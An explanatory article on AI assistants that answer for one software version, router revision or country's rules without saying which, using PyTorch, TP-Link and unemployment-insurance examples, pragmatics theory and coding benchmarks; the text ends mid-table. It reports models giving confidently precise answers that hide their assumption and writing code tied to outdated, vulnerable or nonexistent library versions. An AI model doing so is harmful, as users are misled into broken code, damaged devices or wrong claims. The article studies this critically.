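# When AI assistants answer for the wrong version, model or jurisdiction without saying so

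## Requests that fit several near-identical things

Many of the things people ask AI assistants about come in several forms under one name. A software library has many releases, a router has several hardware revisions, and each country has its own rules on tax and unemployment. When a user doesn't say which form they mean, an assistant often answers for one of them without mentioning the choice. The answer can then be correct for that form but wrong for the user, who can't tell this from the reply.

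### Three cases

PyTorch is a free software library for building neural networks. Its `torch.nn.Transformer` component builds a transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Version 2.1 added a `bias` setting to this component. The default is `True`, and `False` stops certain layers from learning an additive bias, a constant that a layer adds to its output (PyTorch, *Transformer*, version 2.1 reference page). *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) opens with this setting to show how even a minor release can invalidate an answer. Suppose a programmer asks how to switch off the bias terms and mentions no version. The natural reply is to write `bias=False`. That works in 2.1, and the setting is still in the documentation for version 2.14. In version 2.0, which lacks the setting, Python stops with an error because the function does not accept an argument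 of that name.

In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave language models short prompts about public rules, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", with every mention of a country removed. Who qualifies, for how much and for how long depends on where the person lives, so this prompt has no single correct answer. Wang and Suresh count a reply as cautious if it asks which country the user means or names several. The risk is that a model gives the American rules, without saying so, to someone who lives in Germany or China. No error message alerts that person, who may find out only when an office turns down the claim.

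The last example is a consumer device, TP-Link's Archer C7 home router. OpenWrt, a project that writes free replacement router firmware (the software that runs on the device itself), lists hardware versions v1 to v5 under that one name in *TP-Link Archer C7 AC1750*. OpenWrt releases from 17.03 onward make the v1 restart over and over unless the owner removes the wireless card or builds a firmware file without the driver responsible. The v3, however, runs the files for v2 without trouble. TP-Link's own firmware also differs by revision. On the V1 page of TP-Link's *Download for Archer C7*, every firmware file is marked for V1, and the company warns that the wrong firmware may damage the device and void the warranty. TP-Link's owner guide, *Updating Your Firmware* (2020), gives the same warning without the "may". Some brands even change the main chip between revisions, and OpenWrt gives D-Link's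 DIR-615 as the extreme example.

An owner who asks an assistant "which firmware do I install on my Archer C7?" may not know that hardware revisions exist. Even one who does can have trouble finding the revision number. TP-Link usually prints it on a label on the bottom or back of the device, and reminds owners that the firmware version is a separate number. In a thread on the company's forum, *What is the real hardware version of my AX55?*, the owner of a used Archer AX50 said the label read 1.8 but the settings screen read 1.0. The download page had separate entries for V1 and V1.80, but the files under both had the same name.

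### What counts as silent variant confusion

A *variant* is one of a set of near-identical things that share a name, such as PyTorch 2.0, German unemployment insurance or the Archer C7 v1. The *variant family* is the whole set that an ordinary name or description fits. "The Archer C7" fits at least five variants, and "unemployment insurance" fits one for every country that runs such a scheme. An *underspecified request* leaves out something the correct answer depends on. The *default variant* is the one a model answers for when the request doesn't name one.

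*Silent variant confusion* means answering for a variant the user did not mean, without saying which variant the answer fits. It is a label of convenience and not an established term. Researchers have mostly worked on one field at a time and have named what they found there: Wang and Suresh write of "institutional-framework misselection risk", for example. The failure occurs when four conditions hold together:

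1. The request names no variant.
2. The correct answers for the variants differ materially, meaning that the difference changes what the user should do or believe.
3. The model answers for a variant the user did not mean.
4. The reply does not say which variant it fits.

For condition 1, the request is everything the user supplies. A programmer who pastes in a project file that pins PyTorch to version 2.0 has specified the variant in the request, even though the question doesn't include a version number.

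Whether a difference matters depends on the question as much as on the family. OpenWrt lists five Ethernet ports for every revision of the Archer C7, so a model can ignore revisions when someone asks how many ports it has. If it ignores them when someone asks which firmware to install, the answer can leave the router unusable. Some revisions also share the same answer to a given question. For example, an answer about which OpenWrt file to use on the v2 is also correct for the v3. According to a key on TP-Link's download page, hardware versions 1.0, 1.6, 1.8 and 1.9 count as the same.

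Condition 3 makes these failures hard to count, because identifying one requires knowing what the user meant as well as the text of the reply. An assistant could send the same account of American unemployment insurance to a reader in Ohio and a reader in Hamburg, and it would fail only the reader in Hamburg. This is presumably why Wang and Suresh speak of a risk. They measured which country the assistant assumed in each reply, not whether anyone was harmed.

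A model can avoid meeting condition 4 in several ways. It can ask a *clarifying question* to learn which variant the user means. It can answer for one variant and say so, which is a *stated assumption* ("In the United States, ..."). Or it can give a *branched answer*, with separate answers for two or more variants. Some replies only imply the variant. When Wang and Suresh had an annotator record the country behind each reply, a mention of an institution was enough, such as the tax authorities "the IRS" for the United States and "HMRC" for the United Kingdom. A trained annotator can make that inference, but a person who arrived in the country last month may not recognise either abbreviation, and is among the people most likely to need the warning. It seems right to count a reply as silent unless it names the variant in words its reader would understand.

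"Silent" here means that the reply doesn't state which version, model or jurisdiction it assumes. The user may still notice a problem quickly. The programmer with PyTorch 2.0 gets an error within seconds, though the message may not lead them to suspect the version.

### Neighbouring failures

Several better-known problems can look much the same to a user, but they have different causes and call for different remedies.

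*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) separates ambiguous questions containing a name that unrelated things share from those that fit several versions of one thing. "Who is Ben Stone?" is the first type, since several unrelated fictional characters have that name. "Who played Annie?" is the second, since the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014 had different actresses in the role. The paper's example of a question with a missing place, about when *MasterChef Junior* starts in 2018, also fits several versions, because the American and British air dates differ. The distinction matters because users are more likely to notice the first kind of error. A user who gets the wrong Ben Stone will probably see at once that he is a different person, but one who gets the wrong Annie sees nothing amiss, because the actress named did play Annie. The line between the two types is not sharp, though. When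 Su and Cardie compared the kinds of ambiguity that language models and people identified, nearly all the models leaned towards shared names more than people did.

Vague words raise a different problem. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses judges who ask chatbots about the ordinary meaning of words, using the old legal puzzle of whether a park's ban on vehicles covers an ambulance. The puzzle involves only one park and one rule, and no further fact about the user would settle what counts as a "vehicle", so a clarifying question would not help. The paper objects that the judges' practice assumes there is one correct answer. When a request fits several near-identical things, each has its own correct answer, and the assistant only needs to know which one the user means.

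Checking the source usually exposes a fabricated fact, often called a hallucination. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) recounts the case of a lawyer who had ChatGPT write a court brief, which cited more than half a dozen precedents that did not exist. Anyone who searches a database of judgments for such a precedent will fail to find it. With silent variant confusion, checking can seem to confirm the error. The programmer who doubts `bias=False` and opens PyTorch's current documentation finds the parameter listed and explained. The usual advice to verify an assistant's answer against the source only helps a user who thinks to open the page for their own version.

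An assistant can also give a wrong answer about a variant the user did name. One test question in Stuhlmann and colleagues' work asks for the default value of `bias` in PyTorch 2.0. "True" would be wrong because 2.0 has no such parameter. The user has already given the version, so asking for it would not help. The fix is to improve how the system finds or recalls facts about 2.0. An assistant that assumes the wrong version when the user names none can make the same false statement, so an evaluator has to read the request as well as the reply to tell the two failures apart.

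Out-of-date answers and silent variant confusion only partly overlap. Both occur when a programmer on PyTorch 2.14 mentions no version and receives a workaround that only 2.0 required. Variant confusion occurs without an out-of-date answer when the programmer on 2.0 receives `bias=False`, which is too new for them, or when someone in Hamburg receives American unemployment rules, which may be current but are useless there. A model that names last year's prime minister when asked who governs today is out of date, but the question was not ambiguous. Dates also do not reliably put software versions in order. As Stuhlmann and colleagues point out, Python 3.8.10 and 3.9.5 came out on the same day, so knowing the date of an answer would not show which of the two it fits.

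### Training, retrieval and benchmarks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers make a language model in stages. In the first, pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through it, many of them from the internet. When the model's output is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts influence one another. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding the kinds of output that people prefer. The training text can include manuals and forum posts for many releases of the same library, and advice on the laws of many countries, often written for readers who already knew which release or country was meant. The finished model holds patterns from all this text in its weights, without a separate, labelled record for each variant.

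Many assistants supplement the model's weights with *retrieval*, which means fetching documents from the web or a company's own files and placing them in the model's input before it answers. This gives the model up-to-date text but does not by itself settle which variant that text should be about. A collection of manuals for successive releases contains conflicting accounts of the same fact, and an ordinary search may return the wrong one even when the user has named a version, as Stuhlmann and colleagues found with the PyTorch pages.

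A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Most question-answering benchmarks compare replies with reference answers, which works best when each question has one correct answer. A question about one of several near-identical variants therefore has to name the variant, so it cannot show whether the model would otherwise have guessed. To study the guess, researchers have to leave the variant out and record what the model assumes, as Wang and Suresh did. They describe their prompts as diagnostic probes and caution against treating them as a representative sample of what people ask. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cautions that benchmark results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice, because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks.

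## Where a model's default comes from and when using it silently is a fault

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software running it picks one, and that token becomes part of the input for the next step. The probabilities come from weights trained on text about every variant. If a programmer asks how to open a connection with a library that renamed its functions between versions, the old name and the new one both have some probability. Once the old name is in the reply, the lines after it will usually fit the old version too, because that name mostly appeared with the old version's code in the training text. The first few tokens can therefore determine which variant the whole answer is for.

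### How a majority in the text becomes the only answer

Suppose 70% of the text about a library concerns version 1 and 30% concerns version 2, and the model assigns those same odds when a request names no version. A model that always picks the likeliest version will then answer for version 1 every time, not 70% of the time. If 60% of today's users have version 2, those who don't name it will get an answer for the wrong version. The share of text about a version can easily differ from its share of users, because old tutorials stay online after their readers have upgraded.

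Picking a version at random in a 70:30 ratio would barely help, as 54% of users would still get the wrong one. Retraining the model to favour version 2 would bring the figure down to 40%. No rule for silently choosing a version can do better, because the two groups of users send identical requests. A reply can serve both groups only if it names its version, covers both or asks which one the user has.

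Models sometimes turn a small lead into a near-certainty. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, told models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. When that probability was 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in only 2 of 100 separate calls. Using the maximum temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, made essentially no difference. Seven other models showed the same jump between answers at 50%. With three options, the results were messier and varied by model. Because the prompt stated the probabilities, the experiment illustrates the winner-takes-all pattern but doesn't show that frequencies in training text have the same effect.

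Post-training can sharpen a lean or reverse it. In a common method, developers pair the reward for preferred replies with a penalty for drifting from the pre-trained state. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the formula for the ideal result. With two possible answers it reduces to:

odds after training = odds before training × e^(β × reward gap)

Here e is about 2.72, the reward gap is the difference in reward between the two answers, and β is larger when the penalty for drifting is weaker. With the 70:30 odds for version 1 and a reward gap of 0.1 in its favour, version 1 ends up with about 86% of the probability at β = 10 and about 98% at β = 30. If the gap favours version 2 instead, version 1 is left with about 10% at β = 30. So the default depends on the raters' preferences as well as the amount of text. These two factors may not be independent.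 *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a finding that raters tend to favour replies to which the pre-trained model already gave a higher probability, even among replies matched for correctness.

Dierking and colleagues also trained three models to favour one side of disagreements over cultural values, such as individualism against collectivism. When trained directly on the favoured answers, the models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, even where they had initially leaned the other way. The researchers call this "default collapse". In their view, a default should be only a starting point that the user can override, as when an assistant drops meat from its recipes after learning that the user is vegan. But the same training made the models worse at giving the other side's answer on request. In most of those failures, the models also could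 not identify which answer matched the instruction. The training was deliberately one-sided and concerned values, not software or laws. If versions behave the same way, a strong default would also make a model less likely to answer for the right version when the user names it.

Work on "knowledge overshadowing" suggests that they might. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) defines it as a type of hallucination in which frequent knowledge suppresses rarer knowledge that shares its background. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) formalizes it using a popular set and a rarer set of statements that share some wording. Each statement also contains distinguishing words that should lead to its own output. If the rarer set's distinguishing words lose their influence, the model gives the popular set's answer. For the invented library, the shared wording is the question and the distinguishing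 words are "in version 2". A request that names no version is the extreme case, because it contains only the shared wording.

Models may handle names less reliably when their training text uses both a family name and specific names. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) trained language models on text in which invented general terms covered several specific ones. When the specific terms also remained in the text, the models generated both kinds less reliably than other vocabulary. Product manuals have this structure, with "Archer C7" on one page and "Archer C7 v2" on the next. Inside the models, the general terms also did not settle on one meaning, whereas invented words with several unrelated meanings did. This would be consistent with a model choosing the variant only as it writes the reply, though the experiment did not test replies about products.

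A model's default is not always fixed, however. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models, on some datasets, give more varied output than the data they should match. A programmer might then get version 1 on Monday and version 2 on Tuesday for the same question, without warning either time.

### Whom the default fits

Queries can omit facts about the user as well as software versions. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to classify 3,580 queries from five collections used to test language models. It labelled 18.27% as lacking essential information, such as "What is the best team in the league?", and 1.87% as ambiguous. Three models all labelled the same 1,881 queries, just over half, as needing more context. Because that context could be as minor as the preferred length of the answer, the share of queries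 that depend on a version, model or jurisdiction is presumably much smaller.

To find out what models assume, the researchers chose attributes such as age group and cultural background, and for each one sampled up to 1,000 queries whose best answer depended on it. GPT-4o answered the queries with no context, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated from 1 to 5 how relevant each answer was for each type of user. The answers suited people with a basic understanding of the topic better than experts. They also seemed to fit Western cultural contexts, middle to high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults best.

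The evidence for that second finding is limited. People rated the answers to only 75 of the queries, and their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for income, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking. Malaviya and colleagues say the conclusion needs stronger agreement. If the finding holds, the same groups would get the ill-fitting default answer each time, and a high average score could hide this.

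The study also suggests why training might not remove silent assumptions. When human evaluators saw only a query and two answers, they preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%. When the models and the evaluators both had the user's context, the evaluators preferred GPT-4o by 53% to 33%. An evaluator who doesn't know the user's situation can't mark an answer down for assuming the wrong one, so rewards based on such judgements would do little to discourage these assumptions.

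### The argument against a silent default

Some default is unavoidable if a model is to answer at all without asking. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* accepts that models must often settle on one interpretation to be useful, and objects only where doing so leads to harm. The case against leaving the default unstated can be put in four premises:

1. The request fits several variants.
2. The correct answers for those variants differ materially.
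3. The user cannot tell from the reply which variant it fits.
4. Saying so would cost little.

So the reply should say which variant it fits.

This conclusion doesn't require a clarifying question or an answer for every variant. A few words such as "in version 2.1" can satisfy it. But it applies even when the guess is right. A programmer who does have PyTorch 2.1 and receives `bias=False` hasn't experienced silent variant confusion, since the answer fits. The reply is still at fault for not stating the version, because the programmer had no way to know that the answer would fit.

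### What philosophers say about the unsaid

The argument relies on an unstated principle that one should supply a detail when it matters and takes little effort to include. Philosophers of language have long studied when a speaker may leave something out, and their accounts give different reasons to accept this principle.

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), Grice treats conversation as a cooperative activity in which people expect each other to follow certain maxims. Two maxims of quantity are to be as informative as the exchange requires and no more so. Another maxim is not to say things without adequate evidence, which can conflict with being informative enough. In one of Grice's examples, a traveller planning a holiday in France asks where a friend lives and is told "Somewhere in the South of France". The answer is less informative than the traveller needs, so the traveller infers that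 the speaker doesn't know the town.

An assistant that receives an underspecified request is in the same position as Grice's speaker, because the user needs the answer for their own variant and the request doesn't show which one that is. The speaker reveals the gap by saying "somewhere in the South of France", but an assistant that silently uses a default hides it, since its answer sounds as precise as one based on full knowledge. Grice observes that someone who breaks a maxim "quietly and unostentatiously" is liable to mislead. The user expects a helpful reply to mention the version if it matters, so they take silence to mean that it doesn't.

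Grice suggests that people expect a speaker to include a detail if it would let the hearer answer a considerable variety of further questions. His example is whose roof has a hole in it, because a hole in my roof has very different consequences for me from a hole in someone else's. A version number is such a detail, because a programmer who has it knows which manual to open and which later advice to trust. Grice was writing about people, and his full theory depends on what a speaker thinks, but the argument here needs only what readers expect from a reply in ordinary prose.

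In *Common Ground*, Stalnaker (2002) counts something as common ground if everyone in a conversation accepts it for the purposes of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, and so on. He calls the context defective when the parties have different beliefs about the common ground, and notes that they may not realize it. Sometimes the wording reveals the mismatch, as when Alice asks Bob, who is holding his baby daughter, "how old is he?" Bob hears "he" and can correct her. `bias=False` contains no such clue. The assistant assumes version 2.1, the programmer assumes their own version, and neither mentions it.

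Stating the assumption repairs this through what Stalnaker calls accommodation. If Alice mentions that she has to pick up her sister at the airport, Bob learns that she has a sister and adds this to the common ground. Likewise, a reader in Hamburg who sees a reply open with "In the United States" learns which country the answer is for and can object. Accommodation fails when the hearer can tell that the speaker is assuming something but not what. In another of Stalnaker's cases, Alice gestures vaguely towards several women and says "she is the senior senator from California", and Bob can't work out which one she means. A user who suspects that an answer is for a particular version, but can't tell which, has the same problem.

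An earlier rule of Stalnaker's describes the defect more exactly. As Pagin (2007) reports it in *Supplement to Assertion*, an assertion should express the same proposition in every possibility that the conversation leaves open. Suppose the conversation hasn't established whether the programmer has PyTorch 2.0 or 2.1. "You can pass `bias=False`", read as advice about the programmer's own installation, is then a false claim about 2.0 if they have 2.0 and a true claim about 2.1 if they have 2.1. "In 2.1 you can pass `bias=False`" is the same true claim in both cases.

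The sentence "It's raining" mentions no place, although rain always falls somewhere. The philosopher John Perry argued that the place is still part of what the speaker asserts, and a part that no word stands for is known as an *unarticulated constituent*. *The Myth of Unarticulated Constituents* disputes this. On its account, the sentence asserts only that it is raining, not where, and listeners look for a place because the location affects things they care about, such as whether they get wet, whether carrots grow and whether roads become slippery.

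On Perry's view, an answer that names no version can still be about one version, and the reader has to work out which. On the rival view, the answer may be complete and even true as it stands, but the reader can't use it without knowing where it holds. The argument works on either view, because the reader has to supply the variant and will naturally supply their own. The rival view also gives a reason for premise 2. People need to know where it is raining because the location affects what they do, and they likewise need to know the version of an answer only when the version affects what they do.

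### Why the user cannot tell

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) gives evidence for premise 3. Among 471 replies that attempted to answer underspecified prompts, only 27 (5.7%) stated what they assumed or noted that context was missing, and 52% were wrong. The tone of the replies was little help. Hedges appeared in 27.3% of the wrong answers to underspecified prompts and 22.3% of the wrong answers to fully specified ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The search for stated assumptions matched strings of text, so it may have missed some unusual wordings.

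Asking again often doesn't reveal the default either. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) had models write ten programs for each of a set of short Python tasks whose descriptions had details removed. On 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and the benchmark, all ten programs were semantically indistinguishable. A user who regenerates an answer several times and gets the same result may take the agreement as confirmation, but it shows only that the model has a firm default.

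A second chatbot may not be an independent check on the first. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* warns of "monoculture", in which many systems interpret the same expression the same way, partly because developers build them on a few shared models. The paper is mainly about contested concepts such as "hate speech", but it also covers prompts that leave details out. An image generator asked for "a woman in a kitchen" has to choose her age, her clothes and the style of the room, and it defaults to conventions from its training data.

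Several of the paper's other risks also apply to near-identical variants. "Loss of alternatives" means that the user never learns that other reasonable answers exist. "Normative smuggling" means that the model's criteria replace the user's while the result looks neutral. An account of American unemployment insurance that reads as if it covered unemployment insurance in general comes close to that. "Interpretive lock-in" occurs when people reuse a model's first interpretation until it becomes the standard one. The paper's example is a dataset in which the model's labels are later treated as the truth. The same could happen with code if programmers publish the version 1 code that an assistant gave them and it enters the next model's training text, which would raise the 70% in the worked example.

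Other items on the list fit this problem badly. The paper values ambiguity partly because working through it teaches people to think, and it criticizes a tutoring chatbot that gave the green light in *The Great Gatsby* one fixed meaning. People gain no similar benefit from wondering which revision of a router they own. The list is also conceptual and illustrated with cases rather than measured rates, so it explains how an unstated default could do harm beyond one bad answer, but not how often this happens.

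### Objections and hard cases

One objection to premise 1 is that a request isn't open if most users mean the default, since an ordinary person who says "the Archer C7" means the common one. The worked example shows that a majority in the text need not be a majority of users. But even if 99% of owners have revision 2, 10,000 out of every million people who ask will get the wrong answer. A clarifying question would waste nearly everyone's time, and the case for a short label instead depends on how much the wrong answer harms that 1%. They lose only a minute if it sends them to the wrong menu, but if it has them install firmware that damages the device, preventing that is worth adding a few words to every reply.

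The 99% also has to be the share among people who ask, not among all owners. If revision 1 causes enough trouble to make its owners fifty times as likely to ask for help, they make up about a third of the askers despite being one owner in a hundred. A model seldom has data on who is asking, which is a reason to distrust a default based on popularity when the question is about a fault.

The next objection is that the asker should have said which variant they meant. This has some force when the asker is a professional programmer, who knows that libraries have versions. Malaviya and colleagues note that people leave details out either to save time or because they are unsure what they need. People saving time could have said more, but a device owner who has never heard of hardware revisions could not have known to mention one. A model trained on the manuals for all five revisions will often be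 better able than the owner to raise the question. At most, the user shares the blame for the omission, and the answer is still for the wrong variant.

Labeling an answer with its variant may not be enough for someone who doesn't know that variants exist. "These steps are for hardware version 2" is of little use until the owner learns that the version number is on the sticker under the device. The reply then needs an extra sentence, which slightly weakens premise 4, but that is still a small burden compared with a router that no longer starts.

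People who complain that caveats bury the answer are disputing premise 4, and Grice partly supports them. His second maxim of quantity is not to give more information than the exchange requires. He thought the maxim debatable, since excess information might only waste time, but he also noted that hearers may assume the excess has some point. If an assistant replies that "on hardware version 2, the router has five Ethernet ports", an owner may reasonably conclude that other versions have a different number. All versions of the Archer C7 have the same number, so naming the version would mislead the owner.

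Silence is right in that case because premise 2 is false. The philosopher François Recanati imagined a similar case, which *Unarticulated Constituents Revisited* retells. Rain has become rare, and detectors across a territory all ring the same bell in a monitoring room. A light on a board shows which detector went off. After weeks of drought the bell rings, and a weatherman in the next room shouts "It's raining!" He has no particular place in mind and doesn't need one, because the news is that it is raining at all. A farmer deciding whether to cover the hay would need to know where, and would have to look at the board.

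The objection is strongest when a reply rests on many assumptions. Advice about code may depend on the version of the language, the operating system and several libraries. If there are ten such assumptions, each independently right for 99% of users, all ten are right for only about 90%. The objection is correct that naming all ten would bury the answer. Premise 4 holds for naming one assumption but fails somewhere before ten, so a reply should name the assumptions that would do the most damage if wrong and leave out the rest.

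Finally, a model can't flag a variant it doesn't know about, such as a version 3 released after its training. Ignorance would explain why the model doesn't mention version 3, though models sometimes recognise that a request is ambiguous and still don't say so. Premise 1 is still true, because the request fits version 3 whether or not the model knows about it.

A model can name the version its answer fits without knowing about later versions. If the answer includes "This works in version 2," a reader who has version 3 can see the mismatch, even though the model could not have predicted it. For laws, the model can give a date. A person who in 2026 reads "under the rules in force in 2025" can see the need to check for changes.

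A model may not know which version its answer fits, so a confident "in version 2" could also be a guess. A false label would be worse than none, because it would reassure the users it should warn. Grice's maxim about adequate evidence applies to the label as well as the answer. When the model is unsure of the version, the honest reply is less specific, like "somewhere in the South of France" from a speaker who doesn't know the town. The model can say that the function's name has changed between releases and tell the user how to find out which release they have.

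## Software libraries and APIs

When an AI assistant chooses a version without saying so, the effects are easier to study in software than in law or medicine, because a computer can run the code from an answer against several versions of a library and record where it fails. Most changes between versions are to the library's *API* (application programming interface), the functions, classes and parameters it offers to other programs.

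Research on library versions covers two abilities: choosing a version when the request names none, and following the version when the request names one. Silent variant confusion is a failure of choosing, but most benchmarks name the version and so test only following. A model could get full marks on them and still write PyTorch 2.1 code for everyone who doesn't mention a version. Following matters here too, because asking users which version they have helps only if the model can then write code for that version.

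Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* and class the earlier benchmarks as tests of following a version rather than choosing one. VersiCode (2024) covered 300 libraries and 2,207 versions, and GPT-4o scored more than 50 points lower on it than on standard coding benchmarks. *LibEvolutionEval* (Kuhar, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) tested code completion for eight libraries across several years of changes and found that the changes significantly affected the performance of several popular models. Research on *deprecated* functions, which a library's maintainers advise against using and may later remove, comes closer to testing choice because it examines how readily models write outdated calls. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2025) found that models recommended deprecated calls even where newer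 versions had safer alternatives, mainly because of the age of their training data.

### Which version models choose

Wang and colleagues directly tested how models choose library versions. They gave ten models 1,000 programming questions posted on Stack Overflow between 2020 and 2025. The questions covered 267 Python libraries, in a sample balanced so that a few popular ones would not dominate. One prompt asked the model to write a version number in a comment after each library it imported. Another asked for a `requirements.txt` file, which lists the libraries a Python project needs and a version for each.

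The first prompt makes a model state a default version that an ordinary answer would leave unstated. Across the ten models, 75% of the comments on `requests`, a library for fetching web pages, named version 2.31.0, although `requests` has more than 50 releases. For NumPy, a library for numerical arrays, 43% named 1.24.3. At least nine of the ten models wrote `requests` 2.31.0 somewhere in their answers, so a user who checks one chatbot against another may well get the same version twice.

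The models favoured old versions. For every model, the median version had come out well before the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date at which its training text ends. The lag ran from 9 months for Kimi-K2.5 to 31 months for Qwen3.5-397B, but both figures are doubtful. The developers of those two models don't publish a cutoff, so Wang and colleagues used the date each model gave when asked. GPT-5.4, which has a published cutoff, lagged by about 16 months. Wang and colleagues think the models favour older releases because these have had more time to accumulate documentation and project files.

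Depending on the model, 9% to 21% of the version numbers in the comments matched no published release. One that recurred was `opencv-python` 4.8.0, though the real releases have a fourth part, as in 4.8.0.74. Six models also wrote NumPy 2.2.5, which came out after their cutoffs, and Wang and colleagues infer that the models guessed the next number in the series. But for four of the six, the cutoff again comes only from the model's own answer, so those models may have seen the release.

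When an assistant defaults to a particular library version, it can also tie its code to a particular version of the language. On a separate set of tasks, 91% of DeepSeek-V3.2's programs installed and passed a type checker (a tool that looks for mismatched calls without running the code) under Python 3.10, but only 34% did under Python 3.12. Python 3.12 had dropped `distutils`, which many older library releases need in order to install. To check that the version numbers were at fault, the researchers took programs that had failed to install, kept the code fixed and tried library releases up to three places earlier or later. This fixed between 17% and 55% of the failures, depending on the model.

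The paper's headline security result is that 37% to 56% of tasks, depending on the model, involved at least one library version with a publicly known vulnerability. This result needs more caution because when a model gave no version, the researchers filled in the latest release as of February 2026. The most common vulnerable version on their list is Django 6.0.1, which is newer than most of the models' training data, whereas the models most often wrote Django 4.2.0. Some of the vulnerabilities therefore presumably come from the versions the researchers filled in rather than the models' choices.

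Models readily leave out library versions when asked for a `requirements.txt` file. GPT-5.4 gave a version for 95% of libraries when it had to write a comment beside each one, but for only 6% in the file, even though the prompt asked for versions there too. When a file names no version, the installer normally fetches the latest release that the project's other requirements allow. Code that a model wrote for a 2023 release may then run against a 2026 release, with no warning in the file.

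A version comment does not guarantee that the code fits that version. For 152 of GPT-5.4's 1,000 answers, the libraries installed but the first problem the type checker reported was a missing function, a failed import or an argument of the wrong type. The true number of mismatches is probably lower, because on the tasks that came with tests, over a third of the GPT-5.4 programs that failed the static check passed when run.

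### A call that exists in only some versions

Misra, Islah and colleagues (2026), in *GitChameleon 2.0*, test following by running the model's code. One of their problems asks for the logarithm of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which is the log of the probability that a normally distributed value falls below a given number. In recent versions of PyTorch this takes one call:

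```python
import torch

x = torch.tensor([-10.0])
print(torch.special.log_ndtr(x))   # about -53.23
```

The problem specifies PyTorch 1.9, but `log_ndtr` arrived only in 1.11. On 1.9 the last line stops with an error because `torch.special` has no attribute of that name. A programmer might then try the obvious repair, which is to compute the probability and take its logarithm:

```python
normal = torch.distributions.Normal(0.0, 1.0)
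print(torch.log(normal.cdf(x)))    # -inf
```

This runs without an error but gives the wrong answer. The true probability is about 10⁻²³, which PyTorch's calculation rounds to zero, so the logarithm comes out as minus infinity. For 1.9, Misra and colleagues' intended solution is `norm.logcdf` from the SciPy library. That also works with newer versions of PyTorch, but PyTorch can't calculate gradients through a SciPy function, and training a neural network requires them. The SciPy answer therefore runs on 2.1 but may be unusable for the programmer's purpose, while `log_ndtr` won't run on 1.9 at all.

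The benchmark has 328 such problems from 26 Python libraries. Each hand-written problem is based on a documented change that breaks older code. The library versions date from 2014 to 2023 and would have been in most of the tested models' training data. Each prompt specifies the version, and hidden tests run the model's code with exactly that version installed.

*GitChameleon* (July 2025), a preprint of the same work, reported that the leading commercial models (o1, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) solved 48–51% of the problems in a single attempt. The version published in July 2026 adds Gemini 3 Flash, which had the best result at 55.2%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 at 43.6%. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 59.4% with retrieval of the right version's documentation. Newly added features were the hardest kind of change, with success rates of 25–50%.

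Misra and colleagues deliberately picked places where versions differ, so these scores don't mean that half of everyday coding answers fit the wrong version. A failure can also be an ordinary bug, and at least one came from a call that the library merely discourages. GPT-4o-mini failed a problem on Seaborn, a charting library, by using the deprecated parameter `bw`, and the error message came from the benchmark's own test. There is also no human baseline.

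### What LibEvoBench measures

*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tracks every public function and class in 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, chosen because public projects require them most often. It classes an API as *stable* if its name and parameters are the same in every tracked version of its library, and as *evolving* if it was added or removed or its parameters changed. Evolving APIs make up 33–71% of the total, depending on the library. The stable ones serve as a control, because a model that confuses versions should do worse only on the evolving ones.

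The main task uses real code from projects that require a particular version. The researchers blank out one call and ask the model to fill it in. In one example, from a project on PyTorch 2.2, the line is `model = torch.` followed by a gap, and the answer is `compile`. The prompt comes in four levels:

- L0 gives only the surrounding code.
- L1 adds a description of the missing function, with its name and any mention of versions removed.
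- L2 adds the required version, in a comment such as `# requires: torch==2.2`.
- L3 gives the function's name and the version but no description, and tests whether the model supplies the right parameters.

Two other tasks state the version in the prompt but include no surrounding code. In API Identification, the model names a function from its description. In Signature Recall, the model is given a function's name and lists all its parameters.

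A wrong function name is *invalid* if the function exists in the required version but isn't the one the code needs, *anachronistic* if it exists only in other versions, and *unknown* if it appears in none of the tracked versions. A wrong parameter can be anachronistic or unknown. A program can classify each error by looking up the name in a full record of every version.

The Software Evolution Understanding Score (SEUS) combines the results. For each version, let S be a model's score on stable APIs and E its score on evolving ones. Their harmonic mean is

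B = 2SE / (S + E)

This stays close to the lower of the two, so a model with 100 on stable APIs and 50 on evolving ones gets 67 and not 75. Then, for each combination of library and task,

score = average of B over versions − 0.5 × standard deviation of E over versions − 0.5 × A

where A is the rate of anachronistic errors on evolving APIs. SEUS is the average of these scores. GPT-5.4, for instance, has 92.0 on stable APIs and 86.4 on evolving ones, which gives a harmonic mean of 89.1. Subtracting its two penalties, 2.0 and 1.0, leaves 86.1. The published figure is 86.0, because the real calculation takes the harmonic mean version by version before averaging.

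| Model | SEUS | Stable | Evolving | Penalty for inconsistency | Penalty for anachronism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
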